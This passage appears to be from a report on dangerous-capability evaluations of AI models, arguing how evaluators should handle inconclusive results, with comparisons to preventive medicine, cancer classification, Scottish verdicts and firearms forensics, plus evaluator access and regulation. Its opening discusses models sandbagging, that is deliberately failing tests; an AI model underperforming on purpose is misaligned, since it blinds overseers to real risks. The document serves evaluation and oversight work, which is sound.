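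If the possibility of sandbagging were enough to withhold a verdict, evaluators could never conclude that a capability is absent. They need some sign of it, such as scores that differ depending on how the task is described, reasoning in which the model discusses doing badly, or failures on tasks easier than others it has solved. Without such a sign, evaluators can give the verdict and state their assumption that the model was trying.

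### Whether tests can set an upper limit on ability

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish only a lower bound on ability, and this applies to most of these cases. When Mythos 5 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, METR learned that the model could do at least that much. When a model fails, more trials make an "absent" verdict more precise but cannot prove it, because better elicitation might still bring out the ability.

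Barnett and Thiergart partly accept the reply that an evaluator only has to do better than a realistic attacker, and evaluators can have large advantages. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards, access to its unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tools. An evaluator can also train the model on correct solutions, which should make it harder for a sandbagging model to keep failing. If a team with all this can't get the model to complete an attack, a group with only the public version probably can't either.

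An evaluator may have two weeks to test a model that attackers can use for a year, and somebody may invent much better tools during that year. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can then test again and add safeguards or withdraw the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep improving it and the developer can't withdraw it. An "absent" verdict on an open-weight model therefore has to allow for everything people might learn to do with it later.

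The usual way to allow for later improvements is a safety margin. The UK's AI Security Institute includes one in its template for arguing that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm (an "inability argument"). The developer has to show that the model is some distance below the threshold, so that the verdict still holds if the evaluators missed something.

The margin may have to be very large. When researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo better tools, its success rate on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 71%, a 47-fold increase in its odds of success. To be sure that a model would stay below a tolerated rate of 1% even after an improvement of that size, an evaluator has to show that the measured rate is below about 0.02%, which takes almost 14,000 clean trials instead of 299.

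Evaluators can get a margin with much less testing by using easier tasks. Suppose a real attack would take an expert 40 hours. An evaluator could give the model similar tasks that take an expert one hour, and 59 straight failures would rule out a 5% success rate on those. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, a model that succeeds 5% of the time on one-hour tasks succeeds about 0.6% of the time on 40-hour tasks. Ruling out that rate directly would take more than 500 straight failures on tasks 40 times as long. This method works only if the curve has the same shape for this model and this kind of task, and if the short tasks involve the skills the attack needs.

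This kind of margin works only while models fail the easier tasks. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests Anthropic had used to rule out automated research, and METR's assessments of later Anthropic models have relied less on tests that could show the limits of a model's abilities. In September 2026, METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on material supplied by Anthropic (scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview) and on the trend from earlier models. METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain but thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

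METR's researchers had unusually good access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw a large amount of it, though Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published version. Much of what they saw still had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

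## Third verdicts in medicine, cancer classification, courts and forensic science

Doctors, cancer researchers, Scottish juries and firearms examiners have used a formal third verdict, in some cases for decades or centuries. Their experience gives some evidence on whether such a verdict improves decisions or lets people avoid making them.

### The "I statement" in preventive medicine

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) reviews the evidence on screening tests and other preventive care and advises primary care doctors on what to offer. A grade of A or B means doctors should offer a service, C means they should offer it to selected patients, and D means they should discourage it. When the panel can't tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms, it gives no grade and issues an "I statement", for "insufficient".

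The USPSTF panel works through a chain of key questions, such as whether a test finds a disease early and whether early treatment helps. Its guidance calls the evidence on a question inadequate if there is none, or if it has a fatal flaw in its consistency, precision, applicability, or study quality and design. Inadequate evidence on one question can break the chain. The criteria set no numerical minimum, so they leave room for judgement. But they do separate imprecise evidence, which larger studies could fix, from evidence about the wrong patients or from badly designed studies, which more studies of the same kind would not fix.

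The panel can also limit an I statement to the people it is unsure about. The National Academies' *Closing Evidence Gaps in Clinical Prevention* (2022) lists a 2021 decision in which the panel recommended chlamydia screening for sexually active women aged 24 and younger but issued an I statement for men.

Half of the panel's 24 recommendations in 2022 were I statements. *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar* (2023), an article for family doctors, stresses that an I statement is not advice against a service and that other medical organisations often recommend the same services. Under USPSTF guidance, doctors should read the panel's discussion of the evidence and, if they offer the service, make sure patients understand the uncertainty.

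Under the Affordable Care Act, private health plans must cover services with an A or B grade at no charge to the patient. An I statement, which means the evidence is insufficient, creates no such duty, so it has the same effect on the patient's bill as a recommendation against the service.

Between 2010 and 2019 the panel replaced 11 I statements with definite grades, after an average of 8.4 years. Nine of the 11 became B grades, so patients had waited years for a recommendation in favour of those services. This doesn't show that most services with an I statement are worthwhile, because researchers may be more likely to study the promising ones. The average also leaves out every I statement that the panel had not yet replaced.

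It is also unclear how much research the statements prompt. The panel can't make anyone fill the gaps in evidence it identifies, and NIH's *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements*, a list the US medical research agency compiled as a resource for scientists, warns that the statements do not necessarily reflect the agency's own research priorities.

### Group 3 and the one agent that was "probably not carcinogenic"

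The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) is part of the World Health Organization. Its expert groups judge how strong the evidence is that a chemical, an occupation or some other "agent" can cause cancer. After 117 volumes of its reports, the count was as follows.

| Group | Meaning | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 119 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | 81 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | 292 |
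| 3 | Not classifiable | 505 |
| 4 | Probably not carcinogenic | 1 |

Just over half of the agents were in Group 3. The only one in Group 4 was caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon. According to the summary of IARC's evaluation on IPCS INCHEM, a chemical safety database, the experts had no data on cancer in humans. Mice and rats that ate caprolactam did not develop more tumours, and two further studies in male rats found no sign that it promoted tumours started by other chemicals.

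The criteria for Group 4 were strict. As quoted in GreenFacts' *IARC classification*, they required evidence suggesting a lack of carcinogenicity in both humans and animals. In some cases, animal evidence was enough if a broad range of other data strongly supported it.

IARC had good reasons for hardly ever using the category. It asks whether an agent can cause cancer at all, not whether the agent does so at a rate people would tolerate. An evaluator with a tolerated rate of zero has the same problem. IARC also tends to choose agents that somebody already suspects, so its list is not a fair sample of all chemicals.

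In 2019 IARC abolished Group 4 and moved caprolactam to Group 3, which GreenFacts illustrates with caffeine and fluorescent lighting. IARC's experts can now add a sentence describing a Group 3 agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. This matters because the group number alone doesn't show whether researchers have studied an agent at length or barely looked at it.

AI evaluators could easily create the same confusion. At a tolerated rate of 1%, a model that fails all 20 attempts and a model that succeeds once in 400 attempts both get "insufficient evidence" under the confidence-bound rule. The second result is far more informative about the model, so the evaluator needs to publish the count with the verdict.

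### "Not proven" in Scotland

Until 2026, a Scottish jury could find a defendant guilty, not guilty or not proven. Not guilty and not proven were both acquittals with the same legal effect. The law did not define the difference between them, and judges avoided explaining it to juries.

Jurors came up with their own meanings for "not proven". In a 2019 study for the Scottish Government by Rachel Ormston, James Chalmers and colleagues, 64 mock juries watched a filmed trial and discussed it. Some jurors thought the verdict meant that the defendant was probably guilty but the evidence fell short. Others treated it as a compromise when the jury disagreed, and some wrongly believed that prosecutors could try the defendant again. The study also suggested that removing the verdict might lead more jurors to favour "guilty" in finely balanced cases.

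Juries used the "not proven" verdict most heavily in cases where the evidence is often hardest to judge. In 2016–17, it made up nearly 30% of acquittals for rape and attempted rape, compared with 17% of acquittals for all crimes. *Victims, Witnesses and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, a statement by the domestic abuse charity SafeLives, cites this disproportionate use in sexual offence cases as one reason to abolish the verdict. Campaigners also objected that it left victims without a clear answer and let juries avoid a difficult decision.

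Defenders saw "not proven" as a safeguard against wrongful conviction, especially because eight votes out of 15 were enough to convict. It gave jurors a way to acquit when they had serious doubts but were unwilling to call the defendant innocent. In principle "not guilty" already covers this case, since it means only that the prosecution has not proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the mock juries suggest that some jurors did not understand it that way.

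The *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* abolished the not proven verdict. The Scottish Parliament passed the bill on 17 September 2025, by 71 votes to 46, and it received Royal Assent on 30 October. The change took effect for new trials on 1 January 2026. According to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the majority needed for a conviction rose on the same day to two thirds of the jury, or ten votes out of 15.

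The Law Society of Scotland, the professional body for Scottish solicitors, warned in *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025) that these changes were untested and carried significant risks. It will be hard to tell whether the Society was right about removing the "not proven" verdict, because the higher majority was introduced at the same time. The first change may raise the number of convictions and the second may lower it, so the conviction rate alone can't separate their effects.

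"Not proven" was a poor third verdict because it had no criteria, led to no further investigation, and did not affect what happened to the defendant. The campaign against it is therefore a strong reason to give an "insufficient evidence" verdict written criteria, but only a weak argument against a verdict that has them.

### Inconclusive answers in firearms comparison

Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets or cartridge cases under a microscope to decide whether they came from the same gun. They can answer "identification" (the same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". The profession's standard for an identification is "sufficient agreement" between the marks, with no numerical threshold. In a survey that NIST summarises, examiners reported that 20% of their casework answers were inconclusive and 12% were eliminations.

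Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, ran one of the largest tests of firearms comparison for the FBI. They chose guns that would make the comparisons difficult and gave 173 volunteer examiners bullets and cartridge cases from them. For bullets from different guns, the examiners made 20 false identifications, 961 correct eliminations and 1,861 inconclusive decisions. For bullets from the same gun, they made 1,076 correct identifications, 41 false eliminations and 288 inconclusive decisions.

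The error rate depends on what the researcher does with the inconclusive answers.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Left out | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Counted as errors | 66% | 23% |

Monson and colleagues used the first method. The examiners' answers are the same in every row, but the error rate for different guns varies almost a hundredfold depending on how those answers are counted, much as GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating. US judges consider a forensic method's error rate when they decide whether to admit the evidence.

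In 2020, Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes a mistake if the marks contain enough information for a conclusion. If they don't, "inconclusive" is the right answer and a firm conclusion is wrong. They suggested that a panel of independent experts, or the consensus of the examiners in a study, could decide which comparisons contain enough information.

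Critics replied that only the facts can make an answer right or wrong, and that "inconclusive" is not a claim about the facts. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) add that a panel may be mistaken and that its rulings could have absurd results. In another study, a gun left so few useful marks that 15 of 17 examiners answered "inconclusive", although both cartridge cases came from that gun. Under Dror and Scurich's scheme, an examiner who correctly said "same gun" would have made an error.

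In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) say that an inconclusive answer is neither correct nor incorrect, but can be appropriate or inappropriate. It is appropriate if the evidence did not meet the method's written criteria for a conclusion, and inappropriate if it did. Anyone can then check whether an examiner followed the method, even without knowing which gun fired the bullet. This check requires written criteria, which the firearms examiners' standard of "sufficient agreement" hardly supplies. An AI evaluator who follows a formal three-outcome rule has such criteria.

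Swofford and colleagues also want researchers to stop using two error rates to summarise a method, and instead to report how often examiners gave each of the three answers for matching and for non-matching items. A method that always answers "inconclusive" makes no errors but is useless.

### Whether "inconclusive" is a way out

Guyll and colleagues had 228 examiners make 1,811 comparisons of cartridge cases. The results show that "inconclusive" is not a neutral answer, since examiners gave it for 36% of the pairs from different guns but only 6.5% of the pairs from the same gun. They correctly recognised 99% of the pairs from different guns when inconclusive answers were excluded, but only 64% when those answers were counted.

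In this study, an inconclusive answer multiplied the odds that the guns were different by about 5.6, enough to move someone from even odds to a probability of about 85%. For one of the two gun models, the factor was almost 56. A court that treats "inconclusive" as no evidence either way may therefore be ignoring evidence that favours the defendant. Guyll and colleagues want prosecutors to disclose such results.

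The same can happen with a capability verdict, to a lesser degree. In the 299-trial test described earlier, a model that succeeds at twice the tolerated rate is more than twice as likely to receive "insufficient evidence" as one that succeeds at a tenth of the tolerated rate, so that verdict should make a reader somewhat more worried.

Some of the imbalance in firearms comparison comes from laboratory rules. The FBI, for example, does not let its examiners rule out a gun based on fine marks unless they have a gun of the same make and model to examine. But Smith and Wells (2024) found evidence that some examiners answered "inconclusive" when they almost certainly knew that the items did not match. They suggested that some examiners may think declaring a mismatch is never appropriate (Iowa State University, *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*).

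The pattern of inconclusive answers can help show whether the evidence or the examiners caused them. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, imagine two studies, each with eight examiners, in which a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. In the first, two examiners answer "inconclusive" to everything and the others never do, so the examiners are the cause. In the second, all eight find the same item inconclusive and reach a conclusion on the rest, so the item is the cause.

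In real studies, inconclusive answers depend on both the examiner and the item. Luby and Kadane compared how much the rate of inconclusive answers varied between examiners and between items. For fingerprints from different people, they attributed about 20% of the inconclusive answers to the examiners. For bullets from different guns, the figure was about 87% among examiners who were willing to rule out a match based on fine marks. The comparison is not entirely fair to firearms examiners, because the fingerprint study deliberately included many poor prints, which increases the variation between items. Still, examiners' habits seem to have mattered a great deal in the bullet study. AI institutes could run a similar check by giving several evaluators the same sets of results and seeing whether they withhold a verdict on the same models.

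Examiners may also become more cautious when they know someone is checking. The crime laboratory in Houston slips mock cases into its examiners' normal work. Undark (2026) reports that examiners appeared to answer "inconclusive" more often when they recognised a mock case. If so, a study whose participants know they are being tested may underestimate the errors in real casework.

Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, proposes removing firearms examiners' option to decline a verdict. He argues that the option hides how well examiners do on hard comparisons, because they can decline those cases. Examiners would instead always choose between "same gun" and "different guns" and rate their confidence on an eight-point scale. This is close to reporting a probability, and researchers could use the ratings to measure how accurate an examiner is at each level of confidence.

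Houston's laboratory takes a milder approach. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman and colleagues compare an inconclusive answer to the detection limit of a chemical test, below which the instrument can't give a reading. They insist that the option must remain, but an examiner who uses it must record the reason, and a second examiner checks the decision. This looks like the better model for AI evaluators, who also face cases where the evidence would be insufficient however skilled they were.

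### Where the comparison with AI models fails

The biggest difference between medicine and AI evaluation is time. A developer may release a new model within days of an evaluator's verdict, while the I statements that the Task Force replaced had stood for an average of more than eight years. Patients usually still have their existing care while researchers run a trial, but once a developer releases a dangerous model, it may spread before anyone has designed a better test.

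Evidence about AI models also goes out of date. Caprolactam is the same chemical it was 40 years ago, so each new study adds to the earlier ones. But a developer may replace an AI model within months, and few people may still be using the old model by the time an evaluator has settled the question. Research on the old model helps evaluators judge the next one only if the two are similar enough or if the research produces reusable tests.

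Firearms researchers can also measure how often examiners are wrong, because they can test them on bullets fired from known guns. AI safety evaluators have few models whose dangerous abilities are already known, so they can't easily measure how often their verdicts of "absent" are false, or how often they withhold a verdict they could have given.

The incentives differ too, because members of the Task Force do not sell the screening tests they assess, whereas AI developers often evaluate their own products. Crime laboratories are a closer parallel. Luby and Kadane point out that many belong to, or answer to, the police and prosecution, and that this relationship can influence their results even without explicit pressure.

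A criminal court deliberately favours acquittal, because most people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. When evaluators test for a capability that could kill many people, the worse mistake is to clear a dangerous model. Scotland's reasons for treating "not proven" as an acquittal therefore don't justify a developer in treating "insufficient evidence" as "absent".

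## What should happen when the evidence is insufficient

A developer should not treat "insufficient evidence" as "absent", but it still has to decide what to do with the model. Critics of a third verdict think it leads to the same decision as a plain yes or no would. "Insufficient evidence" has the same effect as "absent" if the developer always releases the model anyway, and the same effect as "present" if the developer always adds the full safeguards, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required.

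The critics are right about any policy that attaches one of those two actions to every open verdict. An open verdict makes a difference when it leads to some other action. The developer might pay for more testing and wait for the results, or release the model only to vetted customers. It might also keep a safety margin. For example, if evaluators have shown that a model is far below the threshold without hacking tools, the developer could release it without them.

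The earlier example of Chow's rule assigned a cost of 100 to missing a dangerous capability and 10 to a false alarm. Suppose the developer can also choose a limited release. This costs only 20 if the model is dangerous, because fewer people can misuse it, and 3 if the model is harmless, because the developer loses some sales. The last column shows the average cost when the probability of danger is 10%.

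| Action | Cost if dangerous | Cost if harmless | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without extra safeguards | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Add the full safeguards | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Limited release | 20 | 3 | 4.7 |

The limited release is the best choice here and at any probability between about 4% and 26%. In that range, an open verdict leads to a better decision than either firm verdict would.

If a limited release of a harmless model were as burdensome as the full safeguards, it would never be the best choice, and the critics' argument would hold. Their argument does hold for a developer that publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't limit who uses the model afterwards.

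### When more testing is worth the delay

More testing is useful only if it could change the decision. Economists call the expected gain from a better decision the value of information. The evaluator should keep testing while this gain outweighs the expense of the test and the harm from delay.

Suppose a further test raises an alarm for 95% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. If a model has a 10% probability of being dangerous, the test has about a 73% chance of raising no alarm. The probability of danger then drops to 0.7%, and the developer can release the model without extra safeguards. If the test does raise an alarm, the probability rises to 35%, and the developer should add the full safeguards.

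The developer can still make two mistakes. It releases a dangerous model if the test misses the danger, and it adds unneeded safeguards if the test raises a false alarm. The average cost is now:

0.10 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.90 × 0.20 × 10 = 2.3

Without the test, the best choice was the limited release, with an average loss of 4.7. The test is therefore worth running if the test and the delay together add less than 2.4 to the loss. If a limited release were impossible, the best choice without the test would have an average loss of 9, and the test would be worth running if it and the delay added less than 6.7.

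A second test of the same kind is worth nothing if the first raised no alarm, because even if the second raised one, the probability of danger would be only about 3% and the developer would still release the model. After an alarm, a second test is worth 3.5, because a clean result would change the decision. The evaluator must still count the first alarm, so the probability after one alarm and one clean result is 3%, not 0.7%. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests use the same poor tools, the second is worth less.

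A developer may also value a test much less than the public does. If the developer counts only a tenth of the harm that a dangerous model would cause, the test is worth about 0.2 to the developer instead of 2.4, and the developer would stop testing far too early. This is a good reason not to let the developer alone decide when the evaluator has done enough.

In practice, the probabilities and costs are rough guesses, so an evaluator shouldn't take a figure like 2.4 literally. The evaluator can more easily ask which results would change the decision and how likely they are. Some research is also worth more than a calculation for one model suggests. METR's longer tasks came too late for the model that the old ones could no longer measure, but METR can use them on later models.

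### Release, hold or release with limits

A company or government needs a default for how to treat a model while there is no verdict. Developers and evaluators will adapt to that default, so the incentives it creates matter as much as its effect on any one model.

If developers can release a model when the evidence about its safety is insufficient, they gain from giving evaluators little time or access. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators typically get days instead of weeks. Apollo and AISI, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, partly because its software breaks or tasks need fixing.

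A developer can also deny outside evaluators access to a model until launch, so that they can test only the public version. Charnock and colleagues point out that this version's safeguards can hide the model's full ability, and that usage limits may prevent evaluators from running enough trials for a statistically significant result.

Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. AISI tested a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release. Whatever Anthropic's reasons for declining, a developer loses nothing by refusing an evaluation if it can still release the model when the evidence is insufficient.

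If a model can't be released while its safety is in doubt, the developer has a strong reason to cooperate with evaluators, but the evaluators can delay a harmless model by asking for one more test. They may be tempted to, since people will probably blame them more for clearing a dangerous model than for holding up a safe one. A rival company could also cause delay, for instance by paying for a critical reanalysis of the results.

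A strict hold could also make evaluators too lenient. If an open verdict can block a developer's launch, the developer will prefer evaluators who rarely give one, and evaluators depend on developers for access. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but has received access and tokens (free use of models) from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Of the 15 capability evaluations listed there, METR did 12 in partnership with developers. The other three were of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

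When the evidence is insufficient, a release with limits gives the developer a reason to provide access, because it loses some sales until the evaluator settles the question. It also prevents an evaluator who keeps asking for tests from stopping the release altogether. The limits need a review date, or they may become permanent.

Restrictions also have to cover the uses that create the danger. If the worry is that a model could automate AI research, restricting customers does little, because the danger comes from the company's own use of the model. OpenAI's restrictions on its internal work with Astra were closer to what is needed in such a case.

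The best default probably depends on why the evidence is missing. The developer controls the model, the schedule and most of the information, so it should bear the consequences when evaluators lacked access, time or information. If they had four days and could only send the model prompts, the developer should keep strict limits on the model until they have had a proper chance to test it. If they had everything they asked for but no adequate test exists, the developer has a better case for a wider release, with a fixed deadline for further objections. This exception is hard to defend when the risk is a weapon that could kill millions of people. The lack of a good test does not make the model any safer, so the developer may have to hold it back anyway.

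A rule like this needs a standard for adequate access. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can prompt the model and read its answers, but they get little other information. At the middle level, they also get substantial information about the model and limited access to its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. At the highest, they have full access, can train the model further, and receive comprehensive information about it.

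Charnock and colleagues think the lowest level of access might be enough for a minor update, and suggest the highest when a release depends on the results. Fuller access can also prevent false "present" verdicts, because evaluators can rerun tests and understand the results better. It increases the risk of leaks and requires the developer's staff to spend time supporting the evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both problems with safeguards that other industries already use.

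### Whether companies act on outside findings

A recommendation for a limited release is useful only if the developer follows it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

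Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, or without crediting the evaluator, so the true rate of response could be much higher. But outsiders can't check unpublished responses. The researchers also looked for effects on public policy and found some for 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings. Only one of the 40 involved binding action.

In these cases, an evaluator had found something wrong. Companies are probably even less likely to act on an open verdict, unless they have agreed beforehand what will follow.

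### Silence, vetoes and redactions

Evaluators who can't reach a verdict sometimes publish nothing. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate it trusts. This protects readers from bad numbers, but a missing number is ambiguous. In 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. METR also skips some models for lack of capacity and publishes some results long after it starts testing, so readers can't tell whether it had not tested these models, had not finished, or had a result it did not trust. A one-line notice giving the reason for each model would fix this.

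METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot, also let companies choose a "silent exit", so a reader can't distinguish a company that used this option from one that never took part. METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design, including the silent exit. Offering it may have been a reasonable way to get companies to join a first attempt, but the companies with the worst results have the most to gain from leaving. METR kept more control over the text. It sent participants a draft a week before publication as a notice, not a request for approval, and made only minor edits in response.

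Other evaluations have come with stricter terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's rules for outside testers. They can publish independent tests of a released model without asking, but to test a model before release they must sign a confidentiality agreement, and they need OpenAI's approval to publish. This gives the company the most control over the results that matter most for the release decision.

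Anthropic had the right to veto or redact an October 2026 review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers know this only because the reviewers said so publicly. If Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

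In the same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

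METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows the benefits and limits of such an arrangement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and to say whether its findings depended on that material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

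A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused. Replying for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, in a letter with the same title. He asked for a confidential copy within a week and pointed out that Anthropic could keep the information from competitors without keeping it from the committee.

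Byrne's point seems right. Anthropic's concern about competitors is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but it does not justify making METR the only outside reader. A second evaluator or a government institute could check METR's reasoning without publishing the details.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR thus left the verdict on the threshold open while giving a fairly clear view of the risk. Mowshowitz quotes a firmer view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. She thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had been crossed, based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy. Outsiders trying to judge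 between these two views lack most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but would not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. They could also tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Publishing the evidence is especially important when the verdict is left open, because "insufficient evidence" is an easy answer for an evaluator who has done a poor job or wants to avoid a quarrel with the developer. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible, and mentions that METR did not share its prompts in its report on the Hugging Face incident.

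Evaluators can also say publicly that a company has not made its case. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's conclusion may still be correct, but readers learn that the argument for it is weak and which parts Anthropic would have to improve.

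### What the law requires when results are unclear

The European Union comes closest to putting the burden of proof on the developer. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. If they can't determine this, they should not proceed until they have reduced the risks enough.

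Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code doesn't specify how many trials an "absent" verdict requires, and it has no separate category for an inconclusive test.

The Code is vague about outside evaluators too. Companies have to give them "appropriate" access, information and time, which Charnock and colleagues say can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. In their interpretation, these phrases match their own three levels of access. A company could satisfy the lowest standard with access too shallow to settle a difficult case.

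California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers have to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risks from using models internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law does not specify what a developer should do when a capability test is inconclusive, so that depends on the company's framework. A company would break its framework by not strengthening safeguards after an inconclusive test if it had promised to do so, but probably not if it had only said it "may consider" it.

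New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Audits could help a great deal with access and with checking what a company did. But an auditor who checks a company's conduct against its own framework can't enforce a rule for open verdicts if the framework doesn't contain one.

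Many frameworks are too vague for this. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they graded scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading companies had since published fuller frameworks, but these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

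Lawmakers could fix much of this without choosing the thresholds themselves, by requiring each framework to state what happens after an open verdict, who decides, and by when. A British MP's question in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) refers to proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI on safety grounds. A government with that power would need the same rules, because it would often have to act before the evidence was clear.

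### What a withheld verdict should contain

An evaluator who withholds a verdict should give readers enough information to act on. The following list is based on the practices and problems above and is not an existing standard. It uses the example of the model that failed a hacking task 20 times, with some invented details about the test.

| What the evaluator reports | Example |
|---|---|
| What they tried | 20 attempts at one task over four days, with standard tools and no access to the model's internals. The model never succeeded. |
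| What the results rule out | A success rate above 14% on this task with these tools, at 95% confidence. |
| Why the rest is still open | The tolerated rate is 5%, and 20 attempts are too few to rule it out. Better tools might also raise the success rate. |
| What would settle it | Another 39 failures in a row would rule out 5% on this task with these tools. A verdict on hacking in general needs more tasks and two weeks of work on elicitation. |
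| What to do in the meantime | Release the model only to vetted security companies, and review the decision in six weeks. |

The first row lets readers see whether the developer gave the evaluator a fair chance. It should include the time and access the evaluator asked for and got. If the evaluator had to leave something out, they should say so and explain whether the conclusion depends on it, as METR did in November.

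The third row should separate sampling error from validity error, because paying for 39 more attempts would not fix the problem with the tools. Some questions will have no known remedy. For Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the accurate entry in the fourth row would have been that the necessary experiments would take a long time to develop. A developer that reads this knows that a two-week delay would be pointless and that it has to choose a policy it can accept for longer.

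Evaluators may be reluctant to fill in the last row, since the decision belongs to the developer or a regulator. But they know the weaknesses of the test better than anyone else, and the developer or regulator still decides whether to follow their recommendation. The recommendation should also state what happens if the review date passes without new evidence. For the hacking model, the evaluator could recommend that the limits stay in place if the developer has not provided the extra access by then. If the developer has provided it but the evaluator has not run the tests, the developer could ask another evaluator to run them.
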